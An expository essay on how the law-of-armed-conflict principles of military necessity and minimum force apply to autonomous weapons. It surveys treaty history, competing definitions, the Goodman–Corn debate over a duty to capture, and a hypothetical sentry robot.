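# Military necessity and minimum force in autonomous weapons

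## Military necessity, minimum force and autonomous weapons

Military necessity is a principle of international humanitarian law, which soldiers usually call the law of armed conflict. It allows a party to a conflict to use the force it needs for a legitimate military purpose, and it forbids force that serves no such purpose. Minimum force also requires the party to choose the least harmful means that would still achieve the lawful purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether military necessity already includes that requirement.

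Autonomous weapons make the disagreement harder to leave unresolved. Once a person has activated it, such a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. A human sentry who sees a stranger approaching can shout a warning, wait, reconsider and warn again. A machine in his place follows settings that people chose hours or months earlier. Those people had to decide how it would choose between holding fire, warning, incapacitating and killing. Incapacitating means making a person temporarily unable to act or attack, without intending to kill.

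### Necessity and humanity

The principle predates the treaties on the laws of war. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, traces it through the jurist Emerich de Vattel, who held in 1758 that the right to use violence in war extends only as far as necessity requires. Rousseau added a few years later that people who lay down their arms may no longer be attacked.

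Francis Lieber, a professor, drafted the first single set of instructions on the laws of war for soldiers in the field for Abraham Lincoln in 1863, during the American Civil War. Lieber was not a pacifist, and his code includes the remark that sharp wars are brief. Article 15 permits "all direct destruction of life or limb of armed enemies", along with harm to other people that the fighting makes unavoidable. Under Article 16, however, military necessity "does not admit of cruelty", by which Lieber meant inflicting suffering for its own sake or for revenge. The code therefore treats necessity as both a permission and a restraint, but the restraint is still loose. It rules out sadism and vengeance but barely addresses a soldier who kills an enemy he could have captured.

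Five years later, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 tightened the concept of military necessity. The states that signed gave up small explosive bullets on the grounds that the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and for that "it is sufficient to disable the greatest number of men". A weapon that needlessly aggravates the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, does more than this purpose requires. As Saxon notes, a version of this rule now binds states both as custom and through Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the modern law on fighting. The Declaration's use of "disable" rather than "kill" can support an argument that military necessity includes minimum force. But the states agreed only to ban a type of ammunition, and did not settle when a soldier with lawful ammunition must hold his fire.

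The principle of humanity is the counterpart to military necessity, and it forbids suffering and destruction beyond what is needed to achieve the military purpose. Its best-known statement is the Martens Clause of 1899. Where no treaty rule covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of established usage, "the laws of humanity" and the demands of public conscience. Most detailed rules of humanitarian law are already a compromise between necessity and humanity, so a commander cannot plead necessity to escape a rule that makes no exception for it.

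### The rules that protect people

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates.

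Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions to spare civilians. These include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods with civilians in mind, and giving a warning where circumstances permit.

A person who is out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness is *hors de combat*. Nobody may attack him, even if he was a lawful target a minute before.

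Proportionality has two meanings that are easily confused. In policing and ordinary self-defence, it means matching the force to the threat. In the law on attacks during armed conflict, it protects civilians and civilian objects and does not take the lives of enemy fighters into account. A commander who kills ten enemy soldiers when wounding two would have been enough has not broken the rule for that reason alone. Any legal limit on the force he may use against fighters must come from the protection of those hors de combat, the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, or the contested reading of military necessity.

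The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify targets applies to the specific person or object under attack, never to a category. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not help anyone decide whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Likewise, knowing that enemy soldiers are lawful targets does not establish whether a particular man is one.

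All these duties fall on human beings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a special mandate under the Geneva Conventions, insists on this in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. Machines can carry out technical tasks, but commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they answer for that judgement. Saying that a weapon "chooses" to fire is shorthand for what its sensors and software do after a person has switched it on.

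### Orders

Soldiers usually work from rules of engagement rather than from the treaties themselves. These rules are a military's own orders on when, where and how its forces may use force. They cannot authorise what the law forbids, but they may be much stricter than the law. For example, a government may forbid fire near a border for diplomatic reasons, or require an officer's approval for a weapon that the law would let a private use. Many rules of engagement allow force in response to hostile intent, meaning evidence that a person is about to attack.

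Rules of engagement often include an escalation of force, a graded sequence of measures that runs from signals and warnings to lethal fire. At a checkpoint, soldiers might start with a sign and a light, then shout an order and fire a warning shot, and finally fire at the driver. These steps give soldiers time and evidence of the driver's intentions, such as whether he stops at the light. Soldiers do not always have to go through every step, and most such rules let them go straight to lethal fire if someone raises a rifle.

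A commander's intent is the purpose and limits of an operation as the commander means them, including what the written orders leave unsaid. A lieutenant who tells his sentries to let nobody reach the post wants to keep his soldiers alive. He does not want the sentries to shoot a lost shepherd, but he would not think to say so. He expects them to know it, whereas a machine has only what somebody wrote down or trained into it.

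### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most definitions resemble the American one. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, describes a weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a supervisor can override still meets this definition if it could go ahead without him. The directive, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with comments, applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not ban such weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) corrected news reports on that point in March 2026. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft of November 2026, Lundgren and Wood (2026) take the 2023 wording as the model of what they call the standard view. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also describes this view as the predominant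 one.

A state can choose a stricter test of autonomy. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This allowed it to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition so that it could make this declaration. A test that strict excludes nearly every weapon that a legal reviewer is likely to assess.

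The other definition with some official standing comes from a United Nations group of governmental experts, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report covers only *lethal* autonomous weapons, and how the experts treated that word bears directly on minimum force.

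The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator in those tasks, but that sentence did not mention loss of life. Under a separate clause, a weapon was not excluded by the possibility of using it only to damage objects or cause injury. The final wording, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, includes death in the main sentence by requiring that the system be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

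The chair largely ruled out reading the change as excluding every weapon that its user intends only to injure. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of a session shortly before the adoption, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A robot that carries both a gun and a less-lethal weapon (one designed to incapacitate or repel, with a low but not zero chance of death) therefore falls within the characterization, even when its commander allows only the less-lethal weapon.

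A robot armed only with a less-lethal weapon is harder to classify. Such weapons sometimes kill, so on a literal reading the robot is "capable of" killing. Lundgren and Wood criticize this breadth, noting that even a system that only shoots down missiles can cause deaths when debris falls on a town. If deaths from debris are enough, an occasional death from a less-lethal weapon presumably is too. But the wording also allows a narrower reading, so a reviewer should treat the question as open. The American directive avoids the problem by explicitly covering non-lethal force.

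The chair also distinguished between two kinds of instruction. Personnel may select a particular group of targets themselves, such as a formation they have identified, or they may give the system a class of targets and leave it to find the members. A weapon that works on a class still falls within the characterization. The paragraph remains a working description with no binding force. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the states' conference of November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument without deciding whether it will be binding.

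### Autonomy is not learning

None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. The ICRC says expressly that an autonomous weapon may be technically rudimentary and need not use machine learning. A landmine meets its definition because, once someone has laid it, a footstep sets it off.

A system can also learn without being autonomous. An army may use software that marks suspicious vehicles on a screen and retrain it each month on new images, while a person still decides on every shot. The ICRC counts such software as decision support and leaves it out of its definition of a weapon.

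Engineers can train a recognition system in the laboratory and freeze it before deployment, so that its rules do not change in use. With adaptive learning, new data continue to change the system's behaviour, either in the field or through retraining between missions. Lundgren and Wood warn against including adaptive learning in the definition of autonomy. A weapon that rewrites its own program in use can almost certainly not pass the tests that armies require before fielding it, so such a definition would rule out all autonomous weapons from the start. The December 2025 draft treats adaptive learning as a separate hazard, with a request that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

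### What is in use in 2026

Weapons that meet the broad definition have existed for decades. The ICRC lists close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, active protection systems on vehicles, sensor-fused munitions, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and mines. Except for mines, these weapons typically target objects such as missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Militaries use most of these systems where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and human operators watch almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms and offensive systems and widen the range of targets.

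*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the American LUCAS drone as proof that the problem is no longer theoretical. US forces used the drone against Iran in February 2026. It navigates autonomously towards a target and explodes on impact. Under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon must itself select the target and apply force, so autonomous navigation alone does not show whether LUCAS meets that definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

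Most present practice therefore does not involve autonomous weapons that must deal with people on foot. The record of missile defence is weak evidence of how such a weapon would perform, because a missile, unlike a person, cannot surrender.

### The sentry

Suppose, during an armed conflict, a sentry robot stands 60 metres in front of a post with soldiers in it. The robot has a lamp, a loudspeaker, a less-lethal weapon and a gun, and its commander has set it to act without human approval. At night, a man carrying something walks towards it and does not stop.

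A man walking toward a military post at night with something in his hand may be an attacker, a lost civilian or an enemy soldier trying to surrender. If he is an attacking enemy soldier, the law of distinction lets the post's defenders attack him whether or not he is dangerous at that moment. If he is a civilian on his way to throw a grenade, he has lost his protection for the time being. If he is a lost civilian carrying a bag or a tool, nobody may attack him. If he is a soldier trying to surrender, he may keep walking to reach someone who can accept his surrender, and he may be carrying the rifle he means to hand over. Once he has made his surrender clear, he is hors de combat, but at night he may look much like an attacker to a sensor.

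Proportionality does not settle this case. If the man is a fighter and no civilians are near, there is no civilian harm to weigh. If he is a civilian, he was never a lawful target, and even a large military advantage does not excuse shooting him. The case depends on who he is, what he is about to do, and what the robot does while that remains unclear.

A human sentry in the robot's position would risk his life by waiting, whereas a robot would risk being damaged or destroyed. At a walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, the man approaching the post needs some 43 seconds to reach it from the robot, which leaves time to warn him and for him to respond. If he runs, he needs far less time, and if the object is a rifle, he does not need to come any closer. The soldiers may then die if the robot holds fire.

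No soldier decides whether to strike when a person approaches an autonomous weapon. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others say it begins when a target triggers it. On the ICRC's view, the commander must judge before activating the weapon whether every strike it could make until he switches it off would be lawful.

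## When the law requires minimum force

A commander who has to judge every possible strike before switching the weapon on needs to know which legal standard applies. The legal reviewer needs to know sooner, because the standard determines what the weapon must be able to do. The law requires minimum force in police work, but whether it also does so against enemy soldiers is disputed. Much of what armies use sentries for, such as guarding a base in occupied territory or stopping cars at a checkpoint, is not clearly police work or combat.

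### The policing standard

Human rights law governs police work. Its main treaty on the subject, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily. The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, non-binding guidance that a UN congress on crime prevention adopted in 1990, explain what this means for police use of guns. Officers may use firearms only when less extreme means are insufficient, and only to defend themselves or others against "the imminent threat of death or serious injury", to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger or stop that person from escaping. They may kill intentionally only when there is no other way to protect life.

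Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) divides the standard into three tests, all of which a police killing must pass. The force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force must be a last resort.

One of the best-known judgments on this standard is *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988 British special forces shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. Their superiors had told them that the three had a car bomb in place and could set it off by radio. None of the three carried a weapon or a detonator, and the car held no bomb. The European Court of Human Rights applied "a stricter and more compelling test of necessity" than it uses for most other state action. It accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told, and it did not fault them for firing. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had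 violated the right to life because of how the authorities planned and controlled the operation. They had let the suspects cross the border, made too little allowance for the chance that their intelligence was wrong, and sent in soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

The court excused the Gibraltar soldiers because they had made an honest mistake, but it condemned the planning of the operation. When a robot fires, no soldier has made an honest mistake that could be excused, so only the planning can be judged. A government that set a robot to shoot at a particular sensor reading, with no allowance for a false one, would struggle to defend itself under this standard.

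Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, doubts that an autonomous weapon could meet the standard. Human rights law requires whoever uses force to justify it against the particular person, but an autonomous weapon applies force to anyone who fits a category. She concludes that outside the conduct of hostilities a human being must be actively and personally engaged in every use of force. That would rule out a robot that fires without approval, although no treaty states the requirement in those words. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, reaches a similar conclusion, partly because machines fail to detect cues such as tone of voice. It adds that a person who faces a robot may not know how to behave, and that the robot may misclassify signs of fear as a threat. Better sensors could weaken these objections but not Brehm's, because the weapon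 would still apply force by category.

### The ICRC's rule for armed conflict

The right to life still applies in war, as the International Court of Justice held in 1996, but the law of armed conflict decides which killings count as arbitrary. Under that law, soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a uniformed army cook holding only a ladle. He threatens nobody, yet his enemies may kill him unless he has surrendered or is physically out of action. The dispute is over whether they may still kill him when they could just as easily take him prisoner.

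In 2009 the ICRC published its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, written mainly by the lawyer Nils Melzer. Under section IX, force against a lawful target "must not exceed what is actually necessary" for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (Goodman, 2013) quotes this rule and discusses it at length. The ICRC supported the rule with a formula from Jean Pictet, its former vice-president: if soldiers can put an enemy out of action by capturing him, they should not wound him, and if wounding him is enough, they must not kill him.

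The rule is milder than it sounds and would hardly affect soldiers in a firefight. The ICRC does not expect troops to take any extra risk, to themselves or to civilians, to capture an armed enemy alive. It also says that the rule matters more in practice as an army gains control over the area. Melzer has written that breaking the rule is not a crime.

The section was still controversial. Several of the ICRC's outside experts complained that it had been introduced late in the process. The American military lawyer Hays Parks replied in 2010 with an article subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect", and Goodman remarks that many later critics do little more than refer their readers to it. Complaints about mandate and procedure do not show what the law is. The American scholar Michael Schmitt has pressed a better objection, that states can write such a duty explicitly when they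 want one. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers choosing among military objectives that offer a similar advantage to pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. No article does the same for enemy soldiers, and the ICRC had to derive its rule from the general principles of necessity and humanity.

Goodman, a law professor at New York University, supports a duty of restraint but accepts that this is a weak basis for it. He looks for a stronger one in the treaty text.

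### Article 35: unnecessary suffering

Article 35(2) of the Protocol forbids weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Goodman argues that an injury is superfluous if it brings no military benefit, and that killing is a form of injury. On his reading, the article therefore forbids soldiers to kill a man they could capture just as easily and at no risk to themselves. He limits the rule to killing that is *manifestly* unnecessary, and maintains on the website Lawfare that this has always been his claim. Corn and colleagues think he has retreated, and quote an earlier piece of his in *Slate* that presented capture as the general rule.

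Two of Goodman's examples show where the rule would apply. In one, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned. The unit could easily capture him but shoots him in the back of the head. In the other, a platoon that has cleared a town finds an enemy fighter at the bottom of a well. He has a handgun but no food or rope, and the platoon is in no hurry. Its officer orders three grenades thrown down the well. Goodman is less certain about a variation in which the officer wants to save the platoon's energy for the next day, because the killing then brings a small benefit that has to be weighed against the man's life. He admits that the evidence for that kind of weighing is weaker.

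The drafting history contains evidence for his view. In 1971 the ICRC told a conference of government experts that capture is preferable to wounding, and wounding to killing. A group made up mostly of government experts put the same idea into a report in 1973. In 1974 Hans Blix, speaking for Sweden in a committee of the treaty conference, argued that when two means of disabling an enemy are roughly equivalent, the less injurious one must be chosen. The Swiss delegate entirely agreed with him. States adopted Article 35 in 1977.

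Most of that discussion was about weapons, though, and a rule about which weapons to ban does not obviously govern when to shoot. Corn and colleagues trace the wording back to the St Petersburg Declaration, which concerned exploding bullets, and find nothing in the intervening history that stops a soldier from killing a man he could have captured. In *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (Opinio Juris, 2013), the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar point about one of Goodman's authorities, who was writing about weapons that leave a disabled man certain to die. Heller also asserted that no scholar reads Article 35(2) as Goodman does, a claim Goodman calls extravagant in *Guest Post* (2013). But the drafters knew of the preference for capture and did not write it into the treaty, and Goodman concedes that the Protocol does not expressly contain it.

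The opponents have also misattributed the crucial sentence of the 1973 report. Parks attributed it to Pictet, as do Corn and colleagues, who call it a perhaps laudable aspiration. Goodman shows that it came from the expert group as a whole. This makes the idea harder to dismiss as one man's view, but it does not make it law, since the experts described their report as purely documentary.

The opponents have the better case on the wording when an ordinary soldier fires an ordinary rifle, because that is hard to call a method "of a nature" to cause needless suffering. The article fits a machine's settings more easily. A commander who sets a robot to respond to every approach with its gun, and never with its less-lethal weapon, has chosen a method of fighting in advance. A reviewer can reasonably ask whether that method will cause deaths that serve no purpose.

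The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven was rapporteur of the 1974 conference in Lucerne where Pictet argued that soldiers should use the less injurious of two weapons equally able to overcome an enemy. Kalshoven later wrote that, taken literally, this was untenable, because a soldier cannot carry a weapon for every situation as a golfer carries clubs. Critics often quote this comparison, but Goodman points out that Kalshoven went on to accept the argument for the authorities who decide how to arm their forces, and for commanders with a choice of weapons, although he expected military efficiency to weigh most with them. These authorities and commanders decide how an autonomous weapon will behave. Kalshoven's objection also applies less to the sentry robot, which carries a lamp, a loudspeaker, a less-lethal weapon and a gun.

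### Articles 40 and 41: who is out of the fight

Under Article 41 a person is hors de combat if he is in the power of the enemy, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unable to defend himself because of wounds or sickness. He must also refrain from hostile acts and from trying to escape. The argument is about the words "in the power", which Goodman takes to cover a fighter who is defenceless and at his enemies' mercy, even if nobody has seized him yet. The 1949 convention on prisoners of war used the phrase "fallen into the power" of the enemy. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, Article 41's newer wording can protect people before anyone has apprehended them, for instance when one side has enough superior firepower to force the other to stop fighting.

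Corn and colleagues hold the older view that only capture, surrender, wounds or sickness take a fighter out of the fight. On this view, an able-bodied soldier has to show that he has given up. Until he does, his enemies may kill him even if he poses no actual threat and they could easily subdue him.

The record doesn't fully support either reading. The 1973 draft would have protected an enemy who "no longer has any means of defence". Uruguay, Venezuela and Spain objected to the phrase, and the final text omits it, which weakens Goodman's argument. But the final text lists being in the enemy's power separately from surrender, and several states' manuals extend protection beyond combatants who have surrendered or been wounded. The US Navy's 1987 handbook, for example, ended the right to attack combatants once they were "no longer capable of resistance".

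In *Wound, capture, or kill*, a reply to Goodman, Schmitt (2013) denies that the law contains any duty to wound or capture instead of killing. He adds that soldiers rarely get the chance to wound an enemy deliberately. But he would treat a fighter as hors de combat once his enemies have *effectively* captured him, and he accepts that this would often lead to Goodman's result, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. On Schmitt's view, the commander in the shower may well have been protected already.

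A duty of minimum force would let a robot use a less-lethal weapon on a man who is hors de combat. But Article 41 forbids any attack on him, and Goodman notes that this covers injuring him as well as killing him, so the robot could not use even the less-lethal weapon. Wilfully killing someone who is hors de combat is also a war crime, while a breach of minimum force may not be a crime.

Article 40 prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, and fighting on that basis. Goodman cites the ban on such threats as one of several rules that make an army accept more danger for the sake of its enemies. Corn and colleagues treat the article as one of the specific limits that states did agree on. They observe that a declaration drafted in Brussels in 1874 already condemned refusing quarter and killing those who had surrendered, but did not mention people whom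 an army could have captured. They are right that the rule requires soldiers to accept a surrender but does not require them to seek one. Still, using a weapon that fires on everyone who approaches and cannot detect a surrender comes close to fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors.

### One man or the whole enemy

These readings differ on what a killing has to be necessary for. Corn and colleagues argue that soldiers attack the enemy as an organised whole, of which each fighter is only a part. A commander may concentrate overwhelming fire at a decisive point and kill more soldiers than winning that fight requires, because doing so helps to defeat the rest of the enemy force. On this view, the law presumes that an attack on any enemy fighter contributes to victory, so soldiers don't have to work out whether a particular fighter is dangerous. Three of the four served in the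 US Army for more than twenty years, and they stress that American soldiers learn to fire three-round bursts at the centre of the body once they have decided to attack, and that a duty to consider gentler options would make them hesitate.

This explains a barrage better than it explains the well. Killing the trapped fighter removes no threat that the platoon could not remove by waiting, and the presumption simply declares his death useful. Corn and colleagues answer that far-fetched examples should not shape a law that people have to apply under fire. For soldiers that is a serious answer. It is weaker for a weapon whose settings a staff can work out weeks ahead, although programmers like a clear line too. (Some writers go further and argue that a machine's expendability raises the duty.)

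The presumption also applies only once the attacker has positively identified the target as a member of the enemy's forces, and nobody has yet identified the man walking towards the sentry.

### State practice and the manuals

Both sides agree that armies often hold back. During the ICRC's consultations, no expert claimed that a commander should in practice kill unarmed enemies whom he clearly could have captured without undue risk. The two sides disagree about why armies hold back, which matters because customary law forms only from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. When General Stanley McChrystal restricted the use of force in Afghanistan in 2009, he told his troops that excessive force would alienate the population and create far greater risks. He mentioned law and morality in his directive but called the issue above all an operational one. Corn and colleagues regard this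 as typical. In their view, commanders accept some danger to their soldiers for a better chance of success and remain legally free to stop.

Goodman's critics go too far when they write that no country at war since the Protocol came into force has recognised a legal duty to use the least harmful means. Goodman cites a 2009 Colombian military manual that, in his view, goes further than the ICRC does, but two or three examples are not enough to establish customary law. He adds that his critics have no examples of states claiming a right to kill needlessly. States seldom announce such a claim, so the lack of examples is weak evidence for either side.

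The official manuals do not settle the matter. The US Army's 1956 manual justified lawful measures that are indispensable for securing the enemy's complete submission "as soon as possible". The Department of Defense's 2015 *Law of War Manual* similarly defines necessity to cover all lawful measures needed to defeat the enemy as quickly and efficiently as possible. Britain's 2004 manual is stricter, permitting only the degree and kind of force required to make the enemy submit at the earliest moment with the least expenditure of life and resources. A supporter of minimum force can quote the British wording, along with a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet that limited force to what prompt submission requires. But an opponent will read "submission" as that of the whole enemy, not of the individual soldier. None of these definitions explicitly requires a soldier to capture an enemy whom he could lawfully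 shoot.

A reviewer's answer also depends on which country the reviewer works for. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the rule Goodman finds in it could bind American forces only if customary international law contained the same rule.

### Civilians who take part in the fighting

The judgment that supporters of restraint most often cite concerns civilians rather than soldiers. In 2006 the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected militants, whom the court classed as civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. It held that the army may not attack such a person "if a less harmful means can be employed". Soldiers must always consider arresting him, but the law does not require an arrest that would put their lives in too much danger. This implies that they may have to accept some danger, which is more than the ICRC asks. The court added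 that arrest may be especially practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area.

Corn and colleagues rightly object that a ruling about civilians is no authority for a duty towards soldiers. But they call the limit "arguably tolerable" for civilians who take part in the fighting, because soldiers attack them for what they are doing and not for belonging to the enemy. This concession is useful to anyone reviewing the sentry, because even these opponents could accept a duty to stop the man in the dark by the less harmful means if he is a civilian with a grenade. Their disagreement with the ICRC is about enemy fighters. The ruling binds only Israel, and other courts could decide differently.

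### Between combat and policing

Armies do much besides fighting the enemy during a conflict. Brehm assumes that force from the same autonomous weapon can count as combat in one instance and law enforcement in another, within a single conflict. People therefore have to decide which it is each time.

In occupied territory an army has to keep public order as well as fight. When its soldiers deal with a curfew-breaker or a thief, they act as police, so the policing standard applies. If an armed group attacks them, the rules of combat apply to that fight, but people living nearby do not become targets merely because of the attack.

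Checkpoints are harder because most drivers who approach are civilians, but a few may be carrying a bomb. A driver who fails to stop has disobeyed an order but has not yet attacked anyone. Under Card Alpha, the 2003 British guidance for armed personnel on duty, the decision to fire depends on what a person is doing, regardless of who they are. As Goodman quotes it, a soldier may open fire only at a person whose actions are endangering life or are about to, and only when "there is no other way to prevent the danger", a rule close to the policing standard.

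Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention makes a guard's use of weapons against prisoners of war an extreme measure, particularly against those who are escaping, and requires a warning first. These requirements still apply when a prisoner loses the protection of Article 41 of the Protocol by trying to escape, so a programmer who had read only that article could miss them.

Peacekeepers usually have no enemy to defeat. They use force to defend themselves and to carry out their mandate, and the rules of combat apply to them only if they become a party to the conflict. In Operation Provide Comfort, the 1991 relief operation for Kurds in northern Iraq, the test for using force was again what a person was about to do. The card that coalition soldiers carried allowed the commander on the spot to use proportional force to deter or neutralise a threat once he had convincing evidence of hostile intent.

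Rules of engagement can require soldiers to use minimum force even in open war, when the law would allow them to attack on sight. The reviewer should then check a robot against the law and the rules of engagement separately, because a robot that complies with the law may still violate the rules of engagement. Corn and colleagues rightly insist that strict orders do not show that the law is equally strict.

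### The standard for each setting

| Setting | Standard | What it means for the sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Policing, including police tasks in an occupation | Lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life or of serious injury | Warn and wait; on Brehm's view, a person must take part in any use of force |
| Checkpoint or peace operation, outside hostilities | Close to policing; force answers a threat, not disobedience | Warn; failure to stop is not enough for lethal fire |
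| Guarding prisoners of war | Weapons are an extreme measure, after a warning | Warn before any shot, even at a man who is escaping |
| Combat: civilian taking a direct part | Attack allowed while he takes part; the ICRC and the Israeli court require the less harmful means | Use the less-lethal weapon if it would stop him in time |
| Combat: identified enemy fighter | Attack allowed; minimum force disputed | May fire; on Goodman's view, not if capture is plainly as easy and safe |
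| Combat: person hors de combat | No attack | Hold fire with both weapons |
| Stricter rules of engagement, in any setting | The orders, within the law | Follow the stricter limit |

Suppose the post belongs to an occupying army in a quiet town, the man has ignored a warning, and the robot has no evidence that he is about to hurt anyone. The robot may not shoot him, however close he comes, until it has such evidence. If the same post is on a front line and the robot's operators have good grounds to identify him as an enemy soldier, they may legally attack him at 60 metres without warning. If they cannot tell who he is, they do not yet have the right to attack described in the fifth row, and the separate rule on doubt about civilian status applies.

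The dispute over minimum force matters only when the man is certainly an enemy fighter, has not surrendered, and could be taken alive without danger. A sentry robot cannot take anyone prisoner, so soldiers would have to leave the post and fetch him at night, without knowing who was behind him. Neither the ICRC's view nor Goodman's narrow rule requires them to take that risk. The robot can, however, incapacitate him. If its less-lethal weapon would stop him as surely as the gun, then on the ICRC's view it must use that weapon first, while Corn and colleagues would leave the choice to the commander. Both sides would agree that once the man is lying injured and unable to defend himself, he is hors de combat and the robot must stop attacking him.

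The legal standard for using force can change overnight. Corn and colleagues describe a recording that an American soldier made in a fighting position in Panama in 1989, on the night of the US intervention. For months, peacetime rules had allowed him to shoot only at an actual deadly threat. That night, he could lawfully fire at any Panamanian soldier. On the tape, he watches one approach and says repeatedly that he will shoot if the man gets much closer. Corn and colleagues use the recording to show how hard it is for people to switch between the two standards. A robot would switch as soon as someone changed its settings, but someone would have to notice that they needed changing. At a checkpoint after a ceasefire, a robot still on its wartime settings would make the opposite error and fire at an approaching soldier without waiting for him to pose a threat.

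## Whether an autonomous weapon should be able to kill people

Whoever orders or approves an autonomous weapon decides, long before a commander picks its settings, what force it can use against people. A robot without a gun does less damage if someone leaves it on its wartime settings. There are three broad designs. A weapon may be able to kill people, it may use only less-lethal force against them, or it may apply no force to people and engage only objects such as missiles, tanks and radars. If a man walked towards a guarded post, a lethal sentry could shoot him, a less-lethal one could try to incapacitate him, and an objects-only one could only shine a light on him, sound a warning and wake the soldiers.

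### A machine with no life to lose

The best-known argument for armed robots is largely that they can wait before firing. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army Research Office supported, makes this argument in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He starts from the fact that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed risks his life by waiting, so some soldiers shoot first. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, and can therefore have it follow what Arkin calls a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and hold fire while the target is in doubt.

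The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020) that a robot that cannot tell whether a man is hostile can go closer to see what he is holding or hear what he is saying. No officer could reasonably expect a soldier to do this. The robot can even let the man fire first, because a shot at the robot is much better evidence of hostile intent than an object in his hand, and it may destroy only a machine.

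Arkin also expects that robots will eventually have better sensors than people and combine information faster. They need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. Arkin's example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots also feel no fear or anger. A 2006 report by the US Surgeon General, which Wood summarises, found that soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq were twice as likely to behave unethically if they had high levels of anger. In the same report, 4 per cent of the soldiers and 7 per cent of the marines admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily.

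Writing around 2013, Arkin called his own research "baby-steps" towards such a robot. His laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation. He considered recognising people who are hors de combat one of the unsolved problems, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

Arkin's argument is strongest for civilians in doubtful cases, which he wrote it to address. It matters less for a man the robot has correctly identified as an enemy fighter. Even an expendable robot will wait only if somebody sets it to, and armies want autonomous weapons partly because they react quickly, a benefit Arkin himself lists. A commander with two robots and no replacements may well set them to defend themselves.

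### Wood's argument from necessity

Wood grants everything that Arkin hopes for and concludes that such robots should not kill, because the more capable a robot is, the less it needs to. Such a robot would aim better than any soldier, weigh evidence faster and more fairly, and take risks that a soldier could not. An army normally has to inflict casualties to win, but in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, alive or dead. Wood argues that an army that can inflict casualties without killing must do so, because needless killing is wrong and, on his reading, unlawful. The robot could do this by moving in close and firing at the arms, legs or lower torso, so a version built to kill would breach the principle of necessity.

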